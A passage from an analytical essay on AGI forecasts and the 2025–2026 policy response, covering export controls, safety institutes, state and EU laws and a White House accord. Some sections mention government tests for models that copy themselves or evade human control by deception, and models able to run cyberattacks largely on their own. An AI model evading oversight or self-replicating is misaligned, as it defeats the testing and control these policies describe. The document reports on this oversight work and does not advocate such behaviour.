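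A forty-year lag from ChatGPT's release would end in 2062. AI should spread faster than that, because electricity needed power stations and wiring, whereas a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has probably sped up adoption, but only slightly, because people and organizations are slow to change how they work. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

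Even a ten-year lag would make small effects in 2024 or 2026 unsurprising. The Danish results are therefore consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but most people who expect fast change would also have predicted them for chatbots that could manage only short tasks. In the 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the impacts may be gradual "at first" but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. The blogger also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035.

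The comparison with electricity could also fail if AI becomes able to do a whole job. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but a company could give work to a sufficiently capable AI system much as it does to a remote contractor. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff in November 2026, so employers still had to redesign the work around what AI could do.

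### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies can use AI in their own work before ordinary firms adopt it. They invent the method, build the product and can reorganize their research around it within weeks. If AI speeds up that research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it already has, models could improve enormously while accountants in Denmark notice little change and labor statistics give almost no warning.

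Narayanan and Kapoor gave this possibility little space at first. In their September 2025 guide, they argued that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the system, so better technical design can't remove them. They also thought the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself, but admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if such AI arrived.

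By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced a nonprofit called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first question on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress toward AI that automates AI research. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents.

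The rejected papers are good evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers. They are weaker evidence against AI speeding up research, which it can do without being able to do all of the work.

Even much faster research would not remove every delay. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to ask which parts of that process could safely go faster. The argument works well for benefits that depend on hospitals, courts or large employers. It is less reassuring about misuse, since a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the hospital to reorganize. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense.

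## What the columns asked governments to do

Roose's advice to institutions takes up one sentence near the end of his column. In the Oman Observer copy, he lists six measures that people had suggested to him: modernize energy infrastructure, strengthen cybersecurity, approve AI-designed drugs faster, write rules against the most serious harms, teach AI literacy in schools, and put social and emotional development ahead of "soon-to-be-obsolete technical skills." Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who want stronger defenses against misuse, would support some of these.

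The item on rules is vague enough to cover both a law that makes companies report their safety tests and one that makes them get a license before training a large model, which would cost them far more. Buchanan was more specific, partly because he had spent four years trying to carry out his own proposals.

### Buchanan's chip controls, testing and safety standards

Buchanan mainly argued for export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He told Klein they were "a robustly good thing that we could do early" because they would buy time. A rival with fewer chips takes longer to train a comparable model, and the United States can use the delay to test its own systems and put them to work. He later said on ChinaTalk that a country gets "zero points" for building such a lead and then wasting it.

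He also wanted a government body that could test advanced models. The AI Safety Institute issued nothing binding, and companies worked with it on a "100 percent voluntary basis," he said at CSIS. He thought they would cooperate because the government had expertise they lacked. Employees at AI companies had told him they knew little about the overlap between AI and biology, a subject on which the Departments of Energy and Defense had specialists.

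Companies had to report their safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry. Buchanan said one chief executive estimated that this took about one employee-day a year. He thought government should concentrate on dangers that affect everyone but that no company has enough reason to prevent, such as bioterrorism. He did not want it telling companies which political views their systems should express.

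The episode also touched on security at the AI companies, and Marcus liked Buchanan's comments on how loosely people guarded AI secrets at San Francisco house parties. Chip controls depend on this security because a rival that steals a finished model doesn't need the chips that trained it.

Buchanan defended safety standards with the example of early railroads. At CSIS, he said there were "tons and tons of accidents" until the railroad companies and the government worked together on standards, after which accidents fell and trains went faster. He said the same was true of aviation. A driver can run a train faster when she trusts its brakes, so the example is a good reply to anyone who assumes that safety rules must slow a technology down. Even Marcus, who disagreed with much of the episode, thought Buchanan argued this very well.

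The railroads are a poor argument for relying on voluntary testing. Congress didn't require air brakes and automatic couplers until 1893, about sixty years after the first American railroads opened. By then lawmakers had decades of accidents to learn from, and the equipment already existed. Roose and Klein wanted governments to prepare before AGI arrived, when nobody could yet name comparable safety equipment to require.

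### Klein and Cowen on preparing the government

Klein wanted governments to prepare for AI's benefits as well as its dangers. He explained what that would involve in *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. The economist Tyler Cowen recorded it with him on March 7, three days after the Buchanan episode came out. They discussed *Abundance*, Klein's new book with Derek Thompson, which calls for more housing, clean energy and invention.

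Cowen asked how the federal government should prepare for AGI and suggested laying people off as an early step. Klein replied that the government should first decide what it wanted AI to do, one area at a time. His main example was drug development. He expected that within five to ten years AI would be designing molecules with a much better chance of getting through trials and helping patients. A rapid increase in good candidates would then overwhelm the slowest parts of the system. Researchers already struggled to get enough rats, monkeys and human volunteers for testing, so the government would have to make them much easier to get.

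Klein expected AI to raise the success rate of drug trials and to produce more drugs worth testing, but only the second change creates a need for more trials. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials each year and 10 work. If AI doubled the success rate, patients would get 20 new drugs a year with no extra trials. If it instead doubled the number of drugs worth testing, patients would gain nothing until researchers could run more trials.

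He thought energy would follow a similar pattern. If AI led to better solar panels or geothermal plants, some of the Department of Energy's work might matter less, while the government's ability to issue permits would matter more. He also expected AI to make scams easier, so he thought it was a bad time to push out Consumer Financial Protection Bureau staff who had been recovering money for victims.

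Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was already laying off federal workers that month, and Cowen guessed that perhaps a fifth of its people saw this as preparation for AGI. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell recalls warning someone close to the project that it would damage the government's ability to make decisions. The person replied, in Farrell's paraphrase, that this didn't matter because AGI would arrive by late 2026. This is a single anonymous remark, and *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, calls speculation about AI only one of the justifications for the cuts. By Epoch AI's standard, the late-2026 forecast was too early.

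Cowen favored cutting staff first and letting later administrations rehire where necessary. He noted that Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, had only eight people when it was most innovative, and he imagined the foreign aid agency USAID run by 350 people plus AGI. Klein could picture a much smaller staff in Washington, but said people would still be needed to give vaccinations. He agreed that civil service rules made hiring and firing far too hard. But he did not want to bet on AI running "the Social Security Administration in the year of our Lord 2027," and he wanted to see it working before anyone lost a job to it.

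The year 2027 falls within the two to three years that Klein had mentioned to Buchanan. His two positions are compatible, because a forecast can be good enough to justify planning but not to justify firing people who would be hard to replace. Still, he was much more cautious about acting on the forecast than his advice to skeptical listeners suggests.

### "The 14-point plan"

Klein complained to Buchanan that, with the possible exception of chip controls, proposals turn "hazy" after people raise the alarm. He couldn't reconcile the calm tone of their discussion with its starting point. Buchanan replied that nobody yet needed a "14-point plan," leaving most of the response to AGI undescribed.

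Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist who once worked for Klein, published "Nobody knows what to do about AGI" in Understanding AI on March 14, the day Roose's column appeared. In the subtitle, he asked what taking AGI seriously would mean. Roose's list only partly answers that question, because he chose measures that make sense "with or without AGI," which don't show what a government should do about AGI in particular. If AI took over most office work in 2028, a government would have to decide how the people who had done it would live and how to replace the taxes on their wages, and none of the six measures deals with either problem.

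Buchanan's lack of a plan is easier to defend if his measures are seen as preparing the government to act quickly later. Whatever AI turns out to do, a government will need staff who understand it, somewhere to test it, and the power to get information from companies. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that agencies hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build this expertise.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's early requests in much the same way in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that safety advocates had mostly sought measures that "preserve optionality," such as transparency laws, chip controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. He says these "are not enough" but had felt like all that was possible, because most policymakers could see only what AI did at the time. Politics may explain why an official asks for little, but it explains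 Buchanan's answer less well, because he had left office and Klein had invited him to be more creative.

By the autumn, Buchanan had a larger proposal. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) called for a new agreement between the technology industry and the government. According to Foreign Affairs' summary, they argued that the American way of developing AI was "reaching its limits" and that the country could lose its dominance. Around the same time, Buchanan compared AI on ChinaTalk to the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used far better in the Second. He wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt new models much faster. These proposals concerned national power, but Klein had also been asking about jobs.

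By June 2026 there were many detailed plans. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes one week in which the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, two members of the House had a bipartisan draft bill, and OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules. OpenAI's blueprint would turn several state laws into national ones, stop states from adding their own, and strengthen the body that replaced the AI Safety Institute.

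Klein's complaint persisted after plans were no longer scarce. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies must own their risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Bessent has a better target than Klein did, because a company that warns about its own product can also change it.

### "Overpreparing Is Best"

Roose argued for preparing now even if a shortage of energy or chips, or the need for another breakthrough, delayed AGI until 2036. He compared AI to social media, whose risks people recognized only after the companies had become too big and entrenched to change. He played down the worry that early fears would lead to heavy regulation, because the Trump administration wanted to speed up AI development.

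His call for governments to take a preparatory measure is right if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that AGI arrives, L is the loss the measure would avoid if it does, and C is the cost of the measure.

Suppose a measure costs 10 and would avoid a loss of 200 if AGI arrives. It is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 5%, the point at which the expected saving equals the cost. A second measure that would avoid the same loss but costs 100 is worthwhile only above 50%. A government that puts the chance at 20% would expect to save 40 from either measure, so it should take the first and reject the second. People can therefore disagree widely about how likely AGI is and still agree on a good deal of preparation.

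Some measures are also useful without AGI. If B is that benefit, the government should act when p × L + B is greater than C. A cheap measure that brings in more than 10 without AGI is worth taking even if AGI never comes. Roose claimed that everything on his list was worth doing in that case. If the costly measure brings in 60 regardless of AGI, it is worth taking when p is above 20%, instead of 50%.

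| Request | Worth doing without AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger cybersecurity (Roose) | Yes | Criminals already attack hospitals and companies |
| AI literacy (Roose) | Yes | Students already use chatbots |
| Faster drug approval and trials (Roose, Klein) | Yes, if the drugs remain safe | Patients benefit whoever designs the drug |
| A testing institute and safety reports (Buchanan) | Probably | Both are cheap, and existing models carry some risk |
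| More power and faster permits (Roose, Buchanan, Klein) | Partly | Factories and electric cars need power too, but demand from data centers depends on AI |
| Rules against the most serious harms (Roose) | Depends on the rule | Reporting is cheap, but licensing may not be |
| Export controls (Buchanan) | Disputed | They have military uses, but strict controls cost more sales and strain alliances |
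| Social skills over technical ones (Roose) | Not if schools drop technical subjects | Students lose if the forecast is wrong |

The last item doesn't belong on Roose's list. Teaching children to work well with other people is sensible in any future, but a school that cuts programming because it will "soon" be obsolete is relying on a guess about when AGI will arrive. If it arrives in 2036, a student who began high school in 2025 could work for about seven years while programming skills still mattered.

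The rule also leaves out timing. If the chance of AGI is 60%, acting now on the costly measure has an expected gain of 0.6 × 200 − 100, or 20. If the government could wait until it knew whether AGI was coming, and still act in time, it would pay only when necessary, and the expected gain would be 0.6 × (200 − 100), or 60. But waiting works only for measures that the government can carry out quickly after the warning, and new power lines can take a decade. So if AGI is ten years further away, governments have less reason to hurry with measures that take months, but they still need to start the slow ones early.

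Early rules can also be the wrong ones. Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, argues that regulation tends to lock in the assumptions behind it, and that nobody yet knows how the technology will work. For example, systems that keep learning after release might need quite different rules depending on how they learn.

Preparing for fast AI progress can leave a country less ready for slow progress. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten recalled Narayanan and Kapoor arguing that the best preparations for superintelligence are quite different from those for a normal technology. For instance, restricting the strongest models to a few companies might stop criminals from using them, but it would also deny them to the people who defend a hospital's computers. Roose's argument for overpreparing works only when the preparations don't conflict in this way.

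### Bets on the forecast

Marcus wrote that if language models can't reach AGI, the export controls and data centers may waste enormous resources, harm the environment, and get the country "locked into" contests over the wrong technology. Data centers, the clearest example of a costly measure, are useful for today's AI, but building as many as possible makes sense only if scaling is very likely to keep producing gains.

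Buchanan cited the chips' military uses to deny that the chip controls were the same kind of bet. Those uses justify some controls, but not necessarily the ones he wanted. A government worried about weapons design could target military buyers, whereas Sullivan had wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in computing. A policy that seeks a larger lead depends more on AI becoming very powerful.

The controls are also hard to judge because their purpose is unclear. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little agreement" on their goal. She suspected that people could support anything that would hurt China without deciding what it was for. Marcus doubted that a six-month lead would become permanent, because competitors had been copying advances almost immediately. If he is right, L is small, and the controls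 might not be worthwhile even if AGI is certain.

Marcus's most practical complaint was that Klein and Buchanan hardly mentioned research. He wanted the United States to "hedge our bets" by finding out what AI needs besides scaling, and he was dismayed that the Trump administration was then dismantling research institutions. Marcus has long promoted one of the alternatives to scaling, so he would gain from funding for such research. But his request passes the test he applied to the others, because wider research would be essential if scaling failed and would cost little compared with data centers if it worked.

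*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay 2025) takes the skeptical case much further. Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero. If he is right, a proposed measure is worth adopting only for its other benefits. He fears that governments will spend on AI at the expense of human skills, that officers will rely on it too heavily, and that a retreat from AI investment could cause a financial crisis. These are good reasons to be careful with existing AI systems. His estimate is less persuasive, partly because he defines AGI as a single system that exceeds humans in every area, a much higher standard than the columns used.

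### Harms now and stronger measures

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks talk of AGI gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands" while current systems affect people's lives. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments," because a technology that will supposedly solve everything can justify almost any harm in the meantime. For example, Eric Schmidt has dismissed the climate damage from data centers, saying people won't cooperate to stop climate change anyway, while AGI might solve it.

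The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars hoping for general advances in AI and new military capabilities. The program failed by its own standards. According to the institute, the advances sought in the 1980s depended on more computing power, as did those sought in 2025. The comparison is a useful warning about government spending on distant goals, but the 1980s program produced nothing like the language models people were already using in 2025.

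The institute's complaint doesn't fit all of the columnists' requests. Roose's advice on cybersecurity and AI literacy deals with present problems, and Klein defended people who were already helping scam victims. The institute quotes Klein on a general feeling that the government will have to be taken apart for AGI, but he told Cowen that he had not accepted that argument for DOGE. The complaint applies better to what the columnists left out. The institute wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents to have a say over facial recognition in schools. A rule limited to "the most serious AI harms" could easily exclude both.

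Some readers complained instead that the requests were far too mild. The forum commenter who thought officials should be nationalizing the AI companies or banning their work was very skeptical of the companies' claims, but considered even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 reason enough. At that probability, a measure that costs 100 is worth taking only if it avoids a loss of more than 1,000. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will put the loss far higher, so this disagreement with Roose is mostly about the size of the loss, L, rather than the probability, p.

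But L includes only the loss that the measure would avoid. Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of 5,000, and a ban in one country had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing it because other countries would carry on. The ban would then avoid a loss of 500 on average. At a 10% chance of superintelligence, its expected value would be 50, less than its cost. The case for drastic action therefore depends on whether countries can act together.

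People who take the danger most seriously have asked for advanced AI development to be halted or delayed. Lindsay quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large new training runs. "AI 2040: Plan A," a later proposal by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, lays out a detailed policy for delaying superintelligence. Kokotajlo discussed it on a Lawfare podcast.

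Roose wrote that the leading companies were spending so much that they seemed unlikely to "pump the brakes voluntarily." He meant this to reassure people who feared that warnings about AGI would slow progress too much. For anyone who shared his worry about the most serious harms, it was also a reason for governments to slow the companies down, though he did not make that argument.

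## What governments had done and what they did next

Roose claimed that no realistic plan existed "at any level of government." By March 2025, American and European officials had set up testing bodies, written rules for the most capable AI models and restricted sales of advanced chips, but they had done very little to prepare for the possibility that AI would take over most office work.

### The American position in March 2025

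Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to report their training plans for their most powerful models, how they protected finished models from theft, and the results of safety tests. These included tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself.

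The order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Owners of computing clusters that could do 10^20 operations a second also had to report those clusters. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Officials could therefore use the cluster reports to see who was able to train such a model before anyone did.

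Biden's staff had also anticipated some of the columnists' worries. The order had the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security try using AI to find flaws in government software, and its definition of a dangerous model covered those that could evade human control by deception.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the AI Safety Institute. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register (2025), that required officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. The plan was still unwritten when Roose's column appeared on March 14, and the public could send in suggestions until the next day.

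Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was still formally in place. In it, Biden wrote that the forces behind recent AI progress "show little sign of abating," which is close to what Buchanan told Klein a little over four months later. He made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with AI developers and gave it 180 days to seek tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy were to develop their own classified tests.

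The procedure for handling a bad result was much less detailed. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. It couldn't delay the release, and the developer didn't have to submit the model for testing. This was a reasonable plan for detecting a dangerous model, but it left the response mostly to the developer. The memorandum was also among the policies that Trump's officials were reviewing in March, because Biden had issued it to carry out an instruction in the revoked order.

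The institute was small and its future was uncertain. Congress gave it up to $10 million for its first year, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First Of Its Kind Funding*. That is about $1 for every $25,000 that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration would fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and described the institute as "effectively done for." A week later, *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (Axios, 2025) cited sources who said the institute's technical staff might keep their jobs. The institute was still testing models for national security risks, and no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

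Export controls were the most developed American policy, and a serious plan for anyone who saw AGI mainly as a contest with China. The Biden administration had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and it added the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The law firm Steptoe explains in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* that exporters would have needed a license to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. The rule would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies would have had to comply from May 15.

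### Europe, Britain and Vance's speech in Paris

The European Union had gone further in law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, set duties for developers of general-purpose models that would apply from August 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, would have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. As passed, the Act also allowed the European Commission, from August 2026, to fine developers or order them to withdraw a model. In March 2025 experts were still drafting the code of practice that would explain these duties. Under the final version, published that July, companies are to assess the risk of humans losing control of a model.

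Roose's phrase "any level of government" was too broad as a claim about risks, because European lawmakers had a plan with legal force. That plan had not yet taken effect, however, and nobody knew how strictly the Commission would apply it.

Britain had relied on expertise instead. It set up its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 with far more money than the American one, and the two institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Like its American counterpart, Britain's institute depended on the companies' cooperation. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its emphasis toward crime and national security.

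That same month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety," and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also rejected the view that AI would inevitably automate away jobs. Klein and Roose were therefore asking the administration to prepare for mass job losses that its vice president had just said he did not expect.

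### Reports about jobs

The section on workers in Biden's order called for reports and guidance. He gave the Council of Economic Advisers 180 days to report on AI's effects on the labor market. The Department of Labor had the same time to report on whether existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and job training, could help people displaced by AI, and to suggest new laws. It also had to write guidance for employers.

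Commissioning reports is a sensible start when nobody knows how many people will lose their jobs, but any serious response would have needed Congress to act. Regular unemployment benefits last no more than 26 weeks in most states, which suits people between jobs better than people whose occupations have disappeared.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a similar approach. It called for a research hub on AI and work and for money to retrain displaced workers, while promising that AI would help Americans by "complementing their work – not replacing it." In 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft of *The Great American AI Act*, a leading congressional proposal for federal AI law. Its table of contents lists an "AI workforce policy options report." Biden had asked the Department of Labor for options more than two and a half years earlier.

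The lack of a plan is the best support in the policy record for Klein and Roose's claim that governments were unprepared. It has probably done little harm so far, since the employment data through 2026 show no general collapse, but it would do a lot of harm if office work changed as fast as they expected.

Jake Sullivan has described the Biden record more generously. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that he worked to make the government "ready for every scenario along the uncertainty spectrum," which for him runs from AI as a normal technology to superintelligence within a few years. The published documents don't support this for the fastest scenarios. The 2024 memorandum has a classified annex, so some plans may be secret, but a national security annex is unlikely to include a policy on white-collar unemployment.

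Sullivan's main diplomatic example is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It took more than a year to negotiate. Talks in Geneva earlier in 2024, the first between the two countries devoted to AI risks, produced no significant results. Friedman wanted Trump and Xi to meet about AI at once. But since a single uncontroversial sentence had taken more than a year, a detailed agreement would probably take longer than he thought was left.

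### The AI Safety Institute's new name and budget

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations." Companies' agreements with the center remained voluntary. The center would still test whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems and oppose "burdensome" regulation abroad.

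Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw this as the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to promoting innovation and speed. MacKenzie was right about the testing, which is most of what Buchanan had asked for. But Biden's memorandum had also listed "system autonomy", the item most relevant to AGI, among the risks to test. Lutnick's list of examples left it out, though it didn't rule out testing for it.

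The center's funding has grown slowly. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop reported. The table draws on the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) and figures from IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a much larger budget for the center.

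| Budget for the center | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Fiscal 2026, including a loan from a federal technology fund | About $15 million |
| Trump administration's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| House committee's bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal center | $26 million |
| IFP's estimate for all its "readiness" tasks in the Action Plan | $84 million |

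The House committee approved its bill unanimously. The bill would establish the center in law, so that a future commerce secretary could not simply abolish it. It would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget.

Marcus's call for wider research has fared worse. In the same 2027 budget request, the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's regular funding by $4.8 billion, to $4 billion, though Congress doesn't have to agree. In 2024 the foundation was the largest federal funder of university computer science research, including the kind that might find alternatives to scaling.

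Some of Roose's other requests were easier for the administration to accept. Trump signed an order on AI education in April 2025 and one to speed up permits for data centers in July. The Action Plan also covered cybersecurity and proposed a center where banks and utilities could share warnings about AI-enabled attacks. But IFP points out that the plan recommends actions to agencies and doesn't legally bind them.

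### Export controls, from China to Anthropic

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Older limits on chip sales to China remained, but Trump later loosened them too. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China, and in December Trump said the company could sell the much more powerful H200 there, with the government taking 25%. Buchanan had wanted to prevent such sales to slow China down.

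In June 2026 Lutnick imposed export controls on an American developer, Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that this led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually affect other companies. Sixteen months after Vance's speech in Paris, an administration that had come in opposed to heavy regulation had taken a stronger step against an AI company than anything Buchanan proposed to Klein. Anthropic was releasing new Fable models again by the autumn.

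Axios also reported that the White House's AI team was taking shape "on the fly." Two of the main writers of its AI policy had left or were leaving, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were in conflict over who should lead the response. A White House spokesperson said they were working closely together. The government had the power to act, but it had not decided in advance who would use it or when.

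Earlier that year, the government's preparations had faced a more direct test when Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, models that could carry out large cyberattacks largely on their own. IFP judged the government "largely unprepared" despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends power grids and other essential systems, still had no access to Mythos. IFP was arguing for more funding, so it had a reason to stress the failures, but the agency's lack of access was a specific and serious one. Hacking was also one of the dangers officials had worked on longest.

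### State laws and Europe's delay

California and New York passed the main American laws on advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's in September 2025. It requires large developers to report serious safety incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed in December with a similar law that takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws mainly require disclosure and leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

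Meanwhile, Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from making such laws. In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, and in June 2026 the White House was still pressing Congress to override them.

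The case for a single national law is that a developer can't easily build a different model for each state. But in 2025 Congress had no comparable law to replace the state laws it would have blocked, so the ban would have removed rules Roose had asked for on the most serious harms.

In July 2026, Europe amended its AI law to postpone the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants and grading exams. The delay therefore falls mostly on people whom AI systems already affect, the group that the AI Now Institute accused governments of neglecting. Under Klein's forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive before the second set of duties began.

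### The White House accord and the United Nations

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so the title suggests more than the document contains. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

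The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting that the White House announced on December 3. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

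These promises are more concrete than anything Klein and Buchanan discussed, although Biden's order had at least made reporting compulsory. A journalist can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor's job is less clear. Each company writes its own standards and chooses who checks them, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Listed companies also choose their financial auditors, but those auditors must examine what the law requires and can be punished for doing it badly.

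No international plan existed by December 2026 either. On November 23, more than a year and a half after Roose complained that there was no plan, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

### Did the columns influence any of this?

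The best direct evidence concerns "AI 2027," the scenario by Kokotajlo and his collaborators. In an interview with Douthat that the Times published in May 2025, Vance said he had read it and was worried about such things, but had not listened to Douthat's podcast with Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

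Vice President Vance had taken a forecast of imminent superintelligence seriously enough to read it, but he did not indicate that a newspaper had brought it to his attention or that it had changed a policy. He told Douthat, much as he had said in Paris, that new technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Two months later, the administration published an Action Plan devoted largely to building AI faster.

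No serving official is known to have made a comparable statement about Klein's episode or Roose's column. The AI Now Institute, an industry critic, cites both in its objections to AGI talk. People in government may well have been among Klein's and Roose's readers, but that alone would not show that either writer had changed anyone's mind.

The timing also gives little evidence that the columns led to these policies. Trump ordered the Action Plan in January 2025, before the columns appeared. California's law grew out of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and European lawmakers had passed the AI Act that same year. The columns could have encouraged people already working on these policies, but they can't have started them.

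Axios gives more specific reasons for the administration's change of approach in 2026. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and Amazon told Bessent it was worried about the safety of Anthropic's models. Douthat had wondered in 2025 whether limits on AI would have to wait for a fatal accident. The administration acted before one happened, but only after a company had released a model that alarmed the Treasury.
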